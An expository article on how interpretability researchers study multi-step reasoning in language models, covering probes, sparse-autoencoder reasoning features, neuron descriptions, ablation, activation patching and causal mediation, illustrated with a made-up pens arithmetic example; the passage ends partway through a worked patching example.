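# Causal and correlational methods for interpreting multi-step reasoning in language models

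## What does it mean to explain how a language model reasons?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question, it can produce a worked solution and a final answer, which is often correct. It does this through billions of multiplications and additions that no programmer wrote by hand. Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside the network to explain the behaviour they produce. They usually explain reasoning by claiming that particular parts of the network do particular jobs, such as holding an intermediate result or carrying out a subtraction.

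Researchers reach claims about what a part of a language model does in two broad ways. They can observe the part and record which kinds of text or which quantities its activity correlates with, or they can change the part and measure how the model's output changes. The two methods often identify different parts, and the disagreement is harder to resolve when the output being studied is a correct answer that the model gives thousands of words after the part was active.

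### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their sequence of operations. The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each with two blocks.

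The first block, attention, moves information between positions in the text. It contains several attention heads working in parallel. For the token at position $i$, a head computes a weight $a_{i,j}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The weights add up to one. The head then adds to position $i$ the sum

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W,$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $W$ is a matrix that the head learned in training. The second block, the feed-forward network, treats each position separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, puts every resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the neurons.

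Both blocks add to the vector they work on instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds to. After $\ell$ layers, it equals the original token vector plus everything the blocks have added. Information in it persists unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the residual stream is the only channel through which the parts of a transformer communicate across layers and positions. So if nothing later reads what a part adds, that addition cannot affect the output, however informative it looks to an observer.

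After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A forward pass is one full run through the network, and it predicts a single token. To generate a longer text, the program draws a token from the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A 500-token solution takes roughly 500 forward passes. A rollout is one complete continuation from a given starting point. Two rollouts from the same question can differ because each token is drawn at random.

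### Silent steps and written steps

This arrangement allows two kinds of multi-step reasoning, which the survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls implicit and explicit. In implicit reasoning, the model works through the steps in its internal numbers and gives the answer without writing them down. In explicit reasoning, it writes the steps as text before the answer, and this text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

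A standard example of silent reasoning comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, a sentence ending "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the completion, but the researchers found activity inside the model corresponding to Texas. When they replaced it with activity corresponding to California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step path from Dallas to Texas to Austin is only part of what the model did.

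A language model can work through successive steps across its layers without writing them out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes Claude Opus 4.5 calculating (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in a single forward pass. The top result in a readout of the residual stream was 21, then 42 some layers later, and 49 only in the last layers.

The number of layers limits how many dependent steps a language model can compute without writing down intermediate results. An attention head in layer 30 can read from earlier positions, but only what layer 29 produced there. A result that first appears in layer 60 is therefore unavailable to layer 10, at the same position or any later one. If the model writes the result down, the written token enters the next forward pass at the first layer, so every layer can use it. For this reason, Pan and colleagues describe the trace as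 external memory. They also cite Merrill and Sabharwal's theoretical result that, under standard assumptions, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve problems whose chain of dependent steps grows with the size of the input.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al.) reports tests of 14 models on 43 benchmarks in which the models could not write any reasoning before answering. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model released in 2026, succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes. The length of question that frontier models answer correctly half the time has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, although the uncertainty is wide (167 to 691 days) and some of the questions test recall more than reasoning. An earlier study found a doubling time of 182 days for agentic software tasks with written reasoning.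 Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. An explanation of how current models solve hard problems therefore has to cover the written reasoning as well as the single forward pass.

### Components, activations and features

A component is any internal part of a model that researchers can measure or change, such as a neuron, an attention head, or a layer's output at one position. Its activation is the number or vector it takes on for a given input. Neurons are usually a poor choice of component. Lindsey and colleagues note that most are polysemantic, meaning that each has several unrelated functions. This is likely because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons.

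Hence the interest in features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that someone proposes as a unit of meaning. The literature is loose with the word; Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, list four usages, from single neurons to nodes in a circuit diagram. Many of the features in recent work come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation $a$ as a short list of active features and then rebuilds $a$ from the list. Training adjusts its encoder $\phi$ and decoder $\psi$ to minimise

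$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert a - \psi(\phi(a)) \rVert^2\right] + \lambda \lVert \phi(a) \rVert_1 .$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total activity of the features, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer of them active at a time. Neither term measures what the features mean or how the original model then uses $a$. Different sets of features can also score about equally well, so the evidence may not single out one description, which is known as the problem of identifiability.

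Once a feature has been found, researchers label it by collecting passages on which it is strongly active and looking for what the passages have in common. Lindsey and colleagues labelled features this way, using a related kind of network with 30 million features, and then tested the labels by intervening on the model.

### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) summarises as seeing, doing and imagining. An example of the first level is asking what a symptom reveals about a disease. An example of the second is asking whether aspirin will cure a headache. The third level concerns a case that has already happened, such as whether a headache that went away after aspirin would have gone away without it.

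Joshi and colleagues carry the scheme over to interpretability, with a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example.

- **Association:** do certain activations $h$ go along with refusal $y$? The quantity is $p(y \mid h)$. Researchers often estimate it with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to read a concept from activations.
- **Intervention:** if researchers set the activation to a chosen value $\tilde h$, does the model refuse more often? The quantity is $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$, where "do" marks a value imposed from outside.
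- **Counterfactual:** on this particular prompt, where the model complied, what change to its activations would have made it refuse?

Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at the next. For example, a probe that predicts refusal shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but it does not show that the model uses that information, which is a second-level claim.

### The boxes of pens

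A made-up example shows how much the levels can differ. Suppose a model receives the problem "3 boxes of 4 pens, 2 given away" and replies "so 10 are left". Twelve, the number of pens at the start, appears in neither the problem nor the reply, but the natural way to solve the problem is to calculate it first. (*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* makes the same observation about the seven in (3 + 4) × 2.) Suppose also that a researcher notices three components.

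| Component | What its activity goes along with | Can a probe read 12 from it? | Answer after overwriting 12 with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | The number of pens at the start | Yes, perfectly | 18 |
| Q | The number of pens at the start | Yes, perfectly | 10 |
| R | The word "so" | No | Does not apply |

Later layers read P and subtract 2 from its value. Q's value of 12 is computed from the same two numbers in the problem and stays in the residual stream, but nothing reads it. Even a better probe could not distinguish P from Q, because probes already decode the value perfectly from both.

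In all problems of this form where 2 pens are removed, the model answers 18 whenever Q holds 20, as it does for 5 boxes of 4, so $p(18 \mid Q = 20) = 1$. But if we write 20 into Q in the three-box problem, the model still answers 10, so $p(18 \mid do(Q := 20)) = 0$. For P, the corresponding probabilities are both 1.

The counterfactual question is whether the model would have said 18 on the run that ended in 10 if P had held 20. In the toy case, rerunning it with P set to 20 answers this, because there is no randomness and everything except P stays the same. With a sampled trace, a rerun would differ from the original even with no intervention, so the researcher has to specify what stays fixed, including the random draws. Joshi and colleagues argue that most counterfactual claims in interpretability lack this specification and are actually interventional results described as counterfactuals.

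Real models contain components that behave like Q, at least on some tasks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment in which a model performed four kinds of task on Spanish passages. "Spanish" was readable inside the model during all four, but overwriting it with "French" changed the answers in two and left the other two largely unaffected.

### What should a component be named for?

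A researcher who names components for the text they go with might well call component R a reasoning component, because the word "so" is common in worked solutions. *From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) objects to this kind of work, which ties a component to reasoning because it is active on tokens such as "Wait". The paper argues that co-occurrence fails to isolate what drives the reasoning. Still, recording activations takes little compute and works for millions of features at once, and researchers can use the results to decide which features to examine more closely.

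A second option is to name components for their effect on the next token. This requires an intervention, but only a short one. Suppose that switching R off makes the model write "so there are 10 left" instead of "so 10 are left". R then has a measurable effect on the next word but none on the answer. Li and colleagues similarly criticize methods that capture only short-term effects, such as those within a single piece of arithmetic.

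Integrated Policy Gradient is based on the view that researchers should identify reasoning components by their effect on the final outcome, and the method tries to trace correctness back to those components. P qualifies by this standard, while Q and R do not. However, removing a component that keeps the model's sentences grammatical would also ruin the answer, and few people would call that a reasoning component. An effect on the outcome seems necessary for a component to count as a reasoning component, at least on some problems, but it is probably not sufficient.

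Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half were worded in ways that could suggest more than the method had established. They attribute this to unsettled terminology and do not call the findings unreliable.

### Why distance makes it harder

In the pens problem, the answer comes one word after "so", but in a long trace it may come thousands of tokens later. Li and colleagues write the trace as a sequence of tokens $\tau = (a_1, \ldots, a_T)$. Their outcome $J(\tau)$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so everything the components did along the way has to be judged by that single number.

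Measuring how one component affects multi-step reasoning can take a lot of computation. Suppose a model solves about half of a set of problems, and removing a component lowers its accuracy by five percentage points. About 800 rollouts with the component and 800 without are needed for that difference to be twice its standard error. At 1,000 tokens per rollout, the second batch alone takes 800,000 forward passes, and the model may have millions of components to test.

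Gradients are the usual way to avoid this much computation. A gradient gives the rate at which an output changes with each activation, and one computation gives it for all components. This works well for the probability of the next token, which varies smoothly, but not for the correctness of the answer. A small change to an activation can affect correctness only if it changes a sampled token, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, even for components that matter a lot to the answer.

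The results are also harder to interpret, because an early component affects the outcome through the text the model writes afterward. A component might cause the model to add instead of multiply at token 40, but if the model corrects the error at token 300, the component will appear to have no effect on the outcome. Another component might slightly shift the choice between two openings, one of which leads to an approach that never works. That component would appear decisive even though it holds no intermediate result.

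It is also unclear what the unit of analysis should be, a difficulty that *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) raises and that more computing power would not remove. The same neuron operates at every position in the trace, so an explanation could concern that neuron throughout, its activation at token 40 alone, or the sentence containing token 40. The paper uses the sentence, and treats a reasoning model's written steps much as other researchers treat the activations within a forward pass.

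## What do components labelled by the text they respond to actually track?

Most labels for the internal parts of a language model are based on when each part is active. Researchers run the model over a large body of text, save the activations, and look for a property of the text that rises and falls with them. They do not change anything in the model, so the labels are claims about association, the first of Pearl's levels. A reasoning trace differs from other text in its vocabulary, subject matter and layout as well as its reasoning, so a component that is active on reasoning traces could be responding to any of these.

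### What a probe learns

To train a probe, a researcher collects text in which every item carries a known label, such as a word's part of speech. The model processes the text, and the researcher saves the activation $h$ at one layer for each item. A linear probe then computes

$$\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

which gives one probability for each possible label. Training adjusts the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ on part of the data, and the researcher measures accuracy on the rest. A more flexible probe has a small neural network in place of the matrix.

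A probe's high accuracy can mean that the activations contain the property in an accessible form, or that the probe has learned to work the property out from something else. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to distinguish the two. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to sort words into 45 parts of speech. As a control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random class, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict it. ELMo cannot have learned these classes, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its class. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

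A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% accuracy on the real task and 92.8% on the control, a difference (selectivity) of 4.5 points. A linear probe reached 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26. The two probes look equally informative if judged only by accuracy on the real task. The two measures also ranked ELMo's layers differently. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26).

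Selectivity depends on the control task, and researchers disagree about how to build one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same class in Hewitt and Liang's control. A probe can therefore do well on the control, but not on real language, by memorisation alone.

Probes on reasoning traces need a control for position, because the start of a trace differs from its end in many ways. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an activation from written reasoning into another run will recover the answer. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in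 the main experiments beat this control, which shows that they track something besides position. The average margin was 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

No control task can show that the model uses the information a probe finds. In the pens example, even a selective probe would find 12 in both P and Q. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) tested for use by removing the directions from which a linear probe could read a property, then measuring how much the model's word predictions changed. How accurately a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much removing it changed the predictions. Belinkov's 2022 review, *Probing Classifiers*, treats this gap between decoding and use as one of probing's main shortcomings.

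### Descriptions written from the strongest passages

A probe can only detect a property the researcher chose in advance. Sparse autoencoders instead produce thousands of unnamed features, which researchers label afterwards based on the passages that activate each one most strongly. A language model usually writes the label, and the researchers then check whether it predicts the feature's activity on new text.

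*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives a typical example, using neurons. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 neurons from the passages that activated it most strongly. Using only that description, it then judged whether the neuron was active on each of 20 new passages, half of which had activated it. Guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.565 for neurons in a small conventional transformer and 0.866 for those in a transformer designed to keep few neurons active.

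A label that fits a feature's highest activations may fit its ordinary ones much less well, because the passages that activate a feature most strongly are not a representative sample. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower description scores when the test used only random fragments of text than when it also included the top-activating ones. The SAE features still scored better than the alternatives.

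A more basic problem is that features can receive good descriptions even when the model is untrained. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomized parameters. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were ones that activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for the random models were close to those for the trained models, especially at the larger sizes.

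This is probably because a random network still receives a given token as the same vector each time and turns it into similar activations. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is accurately described as "active on the word 'wait'" in a network that has learned nothing. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores fell to near chance.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, whereas features of the random models tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. They claim only that a high average description score does not show that SAEs find something extra in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing extra.

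### Selecting features for reasoning

The usual way to find reasoning features is to compare activations on reasoning text with activations on other text. For feature $i$, researchers take the highest activation in each passage and average it over the reasoning passages ($\bar a_i^{R}$) and over the other passages ($\bar a_i^{N}$). They then compute Cohen's $d$:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{R} - \bar a_i^{N}}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{(n_R - 1)s_R^2 + (n_N - 1)s_N^2}{n_R + n_N - 2}},$$

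where $n_R$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of passages and $s_R$ and $s_N$ are the standard deviations of the feature's activations in the two groups. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Even a large effect leaves a lot of overlap. If the activations followed normal distributions with equal spread, a $d$ of 0.8 would mean that a random reasoning passage activates the feature more than a random other passage about 71% of the time.

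Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, selected features by their response to particular words. They compared solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with reference solutions to the same problems, and listed the words that DeepSeek-R1 used much more often. After removing words that are common in books, they chose ten that express uncertainty, reflection or exploration, the kind of language to which "wait" and "perhaps" belong. They then scored 65,536 SAE features from one layer of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a smaller reasoning model:

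$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu(i, D_R)}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_R)}\, H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu(i, D_{\neg R})}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_{\neg R})}.$$

Here $\mu(i, D)$ is the feature's average activation over a set of tokens. $D_R$ contains the tokens from two before to three after each of the ten words, and $D_{\neg R}$ contains all other tokens. $H_i$ runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the feature responds equally to all ten words, so features that respond to only one or two score lower. The researchers read the passages that most strongly activated each of the top 200 features and kept 46 features that seemed to match uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

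This selection guarantees that the features correlate with the chosen words. To test whether they also affect the model's reasoning, Galichin and colleagues steered the model: while it generated text, they added a feature's direction to its activations at twice the feature's maximum strength. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 9 of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 made little difference or lowered it by up to two points, and 8 lowered it by up to four. They then ran the full evaluation on the nine best features and on feature 3942, which shortened the model's reasoning. For some of these features, the table gives accuracy by majority vote over four answers and the average length of the reasoning in tokens.

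| Feature steered | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12,400) | 93.2% (3,900) | 50.0% (7,900) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12,000) | 95.0% (3,600) | 53.0% (7,500) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14,700) | 95.4% (4,100) | 52.0% (8,500) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14,100) | 94.0% (4,700) | 51.0% (9,000) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11,100) | 93.0% (3,400) | 46.5% (6,700) |

The gains are modest evidence. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the largest improvement is from 16 correct answers to 20, and an increase to 56.7% is one extra problem. The MATH-500 results are probably too favourable, because Galichin and colleagues used the same benchmark to choose nine of the ten features. The gains are also measured against no steering, not against steering in a random direction. However, longer reasoning alone does not explain them, because feature 61104 gave the largest gain on AIME and slightly shortened the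 reasoning on all three benchmarks.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the features are not just word detectors. Galichin and colleagues took an SAE trained on a base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and ordinary text, and continued training it with different combinations of model and text. None of the 46 features were present at the start. Only 4% appeared when the base model processed reasoning traces, and none when the reasoning model processed ordinary text. With the reasoning model and reasoning traces together, 60% or 51% appeared, depending on which the researchers introduced first. If the features only responded to words, we would expect more to appear when the base model processed those same words. However, the test counts a feature as present only if its direction is similar enough to the original, and the researchers acknowledge that fine-tuning may rotate a direction without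 changing what it represents.

### Triggering the features with a few words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, directly tested whether such features respond to reasoning or to its typical wording. They studied 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset across six open-weight models, and included the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained. The reasoning text came from worked solutions to difficult mathematics problems or from a general question-and-answer dataset. The comparison text came from the Pile, a large collection of general text. For each combination, they took the 100 features with the highest Cohen's $d$.

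They counted a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it met three conditions. It had to be reliably active on reasoning and much less active on other text. It had to stay inactive on phrases that merely sound like reasoning, such as "therefore". And it had to stay active when a paraphrase changed the wording of the reasoning but not the logic.

For the second condition, the researchers found the tokens and short phrases that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into non-reasoning text. For example, they put three tokens at the beginning, scattered them through the passage or substituted them for random words. They calculated Cohen's $d$ between the altered and unaltered passages and classified each feature by the insertion method with the largest effect. The shares in the table combine the 14 configurations in the main text.

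| Effect of the inserted words | Threshold | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | $d \ge 0.8$, $p < 0.01$ | 44% |
| Medium | $0.5 \le d < 0.8$, $p < 0.01$ | 12% |
| Small | $0.2 \le d < 0.5$, $p < 0.05$ | 18% |
| Negligible | $d < 0.2$ or $p \ge 0.05$ | 26% |

The inserted words had at least a small effect on 45% to 90% of the candidates, depending on the configuration. (The first version of the paper, from January 2026, gave 59% to 94% over 20 configurations.) The main text reports large effects for 23% to 66% of the candidates. For the SAE from Galichin and colleagues, the inserted words had at least a small effect on 77% of the candidates with the mathematics data and 59% with the general data, although Ma and colleagues selected these candidates by Cohen's $d$ rather than ReasonScore.

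A second test covered up to 20 features per configuration that had not responded to inserted words. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, received the tokens and passages that most strongly activated a feature and proposed a hypothesis about what it detected. It then wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning meant not to. Non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if it produced more than half of the feature's maximum activation on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop early after finding three counterexamples of each kind.

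None of the 248 features passed. Many responded to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", and others to formal openings such as "We are given".

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B-Instruct with its three highest-ranked features from one layer. No feature improved accuracy on AIME or GPQA. The paper's summary describes the changes as minimal, but one feature reduced accuracy on GPQA from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing would score about 25% because GPQA questions have four options, so the steering probably damaged the model's ability to give a usable answer. Steering with this feature clearly had an effect, but that does not show that the feature takes part in reasoning. The results do not contradict those of Galichin and colleagues, who used a different model and chose most of their features because steering with them had already raised accuracy.

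### Why sparse autoencoders might favour wording

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this pattern. Suppose that an activation during reasoning has two parts:

$$h = a v_1 + b g.$$

The first is a fixed direction $v_1$ that accompanies a recurring cue, such as the word "wait". The second, $g$, represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, and is spread randomly over $k - 1$ other directions. We describe $h$ using the sparsity penalty that SAEs use, with strength $\lambda$. In this idealised setting, the penalty shrinks the magnitude of every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets coordinates with magnitudes below $\lambda/2$ to zero.

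For example, let $a = b = 1$, $k - 1 = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, so that the two parts have equal energy on average. The cue's coordinate of 1 shrinks to 0.7. The other part has 100 coordinates with a typical size of 0.1, almost all of which fall below the cut-off of 0.3. The paper's theorem implies that less than 0.3% of this part's energy survives, so the SAE would keep the cue and lose nearly all of the other part.

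The conclusion depends on treating the reasoning as random variation with no stable direction. If a model represented "this step contradicts an earlier one" along a consistent direction, then by the same mathematics the SAE would preserve it just as it preserves the cue. So the theorem explains how an SAE could miss reasoning that is spread out, but it doesn't establish whether reasoning is spread out in real models. Ma and colleagues describe the theory as motivation for their experiments.

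### How much the negative result shows

The experiments give good reason not to call a feature a reasoning feature just because it is more active on reasoning text. They are weaker evidence about what the features do, and even weaker evidence about whether the model contains components for reasoning.

One reason is that the definition is very demanding. A feature fails if a capable language model, with repeated attempts and feedback, can find a handful of exceptions, and many useful features might fail such a search. The paper's main experiments include only candidate reasoning features, so they don't show how the procedure treats features whose labels nobody disputes, such as one for a programming language. The insertion test is also limited, because a feature can show a large difference between altered and unaltered text and still respond far more strongly to actual reasoning.

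The definition may also describe the wrong kind of component. It requires features to be active whenever a model reasons and quiet otherwise, but the intermediate steps in a calculation are usually about something specific. In the Dallas example, the middle step was Texas. A feature for Texas would presumably also be active on an ordinary article about the state, so it would fail the first condition. The same goes for component P in the pens example. Comparing reasoning text with other text would be unlikely to find either.

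A feature that responds to a word can also affect the answer. If a model writes "wait" and then checks its work, a feature that makes "wait" more likely could lead it to correct a mistake. Ma and colleagues accept that steering such a feature may produce more backtracking, but they dispute that the feature represents backtracking.

Finally, the search covered the top 100 features of particular SAEs, one layer at a time. Ma and colleagues say that their results do not exclude the possibility that reasoning is distributed across many features or takes a form that SAEs do not capture. Their theory predicts that an SAE would miss reasoning spread over many directions, even if the model relies on it.

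### Describing neurons by what they do

Some recent work returns to neurons and labels them by their effects as well as by the text that activates them. Each feed-forward neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so researchers can examine what it adds separately from what triggers it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", but an automated description of when it is active does not mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

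*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies the idea more broadly to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers trace which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then group the cases into "modes". (*NeuronScope* (2026) instead groups a neuron's activity by the meaning of the text.) Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal importance. AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them.

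Given a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy comparison, since random text rarely resembles what the neuron responds to. In a more informative test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model worse, and then supplied activations that a model had predicted from the description alone. This reversed 73% of the damage that the procedure could have repaired. A description that captured only incidental features of the text would probably not do this. The result applies to strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues found to have most of the effect on the rest of the model.

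Goodfire also argues for neurons on the grounds that the model needs few of them at a time. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the Goodfire essay that preceded the study, concludes as a working hypothesis that researchers can study networks directly, without first translating them into learned features.

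The sparsity result may not make large models easy to describe. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on the increase in error. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as size increased. But larger models have many more neurons, so the largest still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

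Labels based on a neuron's output can help predict behaviour. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by both their triggers and their outputs, and steered models with them about as well as with trained methods. In multi-step reasoning, though, a neuron's output at one token is only the start of its effect. Component R in the pens example could be accurately labelled "makes the word 'so' more likely", but a researcher would still have to switch it off to learn that the answer does not depend on it.

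## How do ablation and patching measure a component's effect?

To switch off a component, a researcher replaces its activation and lets the rest of the network run as usual. The replacement could be zero, an average, or the activation from a different prompt. Each option measures something different about the component, and the same components can rank differently depending on which one the researcher uses.

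### Ablation

Ablation replaces an activation with a value that does not depend on the current prompt, most simply zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer OpenAI model. Later layers may rely on a component's average output as a constant, and setting the component to zero removes that constant along with the information about the current prompt.

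Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts, which removes information that varies across the set but keeps what is constant. Wang and colleagues studied sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and end with "John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Every such sentence repeats one name, and the model uses the repetition to find the answer. Averaging over these sentences would have preserved this repetition, so the researchers averaged over sentences with three different names.

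Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another prompt chosen at random, so the new value is one that occurs on a real input.

In the pens example, suppose that P's activation is the number of pens at the start, and that half the reference problems have three boxes and half have five. On the three-box problem, zero ablation makes the model answer −2. Mean ablation sets the activation to 16, which makes the answer 14, and resampling makes it 18 if it draws a five-box problem. But mean ablation would have no effect on a four-box problem, where P's activation is already 16, so researchers average the effect over many prompts.

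### Activation patching

In activation patching, researchers write two prompts that differ in one respect, save an activation from one run and insert it into the other. The difference between the prompts determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark, and patching from an Italian translation locates those that store the language, while ablation would detect both.

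*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) applied this kind of intervention to gender bias in language models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau et al., 2022) used it to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. Meng and colleagues ran the model normally, ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's name, and then repeated the noisy run with one activation restored to its normal value. Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points.

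Wang and colleagues then traced a circuit, a set of components that together produce a behaviour. It contained 26 attention heads, and when they mean-ablated the other heads, the model kept 87% of its preference for the correct name.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis gives these measurements a precise meaning. Let $x^*$ be the original prompt, $x$ the changed prompt, $Z$ the component and $Y$ the output. Write $Y(x, Z_{x^*})$ for the output when the model runs on $x$ but the component takes the value it has on $x^*$. The definitions are Pearl's, from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), which first appeared in 2001:

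$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(x, Z_x)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(x^*, Z_{x^*})]$$

$$\mathrm{NDE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(x, Z_{x^*})] - \mathbb{E}[Y(x^*, Z_{x^*})]$$

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(x^*, Z_x)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(x^*, Z_{x^*})]$$

The total effect (TE) is how much the output changes when the prompt changes and all components respond. The natural direct effect (NDE) is how much the output changes when the prompt changes but the component keeps its old value. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is how much the output changes when the prompt stays the same but the component is given its value from the new prompt, as in activation patching.

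A researcher can measure the effect of changing a word by running the same model on both prompts, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Vig and colleagues compared "The nurse said that" with "The man said that". After the first prompt, GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After the second, the ratio was 13.1. The total effect, measured as the proportional change in the ratio, was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure the indirect effect through a neuron or attention head, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave that component the value it takes after "man". On one dataset, intervening on 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them.

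### A worked example

In this example, the clean prompt is the three-box problem, whose answer is 10, and the corrupted prompt is the five-box problem, whose answer is 18. The outcome is the logit difference, which is the model's score for "10" minus its score for "18", both taken before the model converts scores into probabilities. The table gives made-up values for the four combinations of prompt and activation.

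| Prompt | P from the three-box run | P from the five-box run |
|---|---|---|
| Three boxes | +4 | −1 |
| Five boxes | +2 | −4 |

Changing the prompt from five boxes to three raises the logit difference from −4 to +4, a total effect of 8. Keeping the five-box prompt but inserting P's activation from the three-box run raises it to +2, an indirect effect of 6. The share restored is

$$\frac{2 - (-4)}{4 - (-4)} = 75\%.$$

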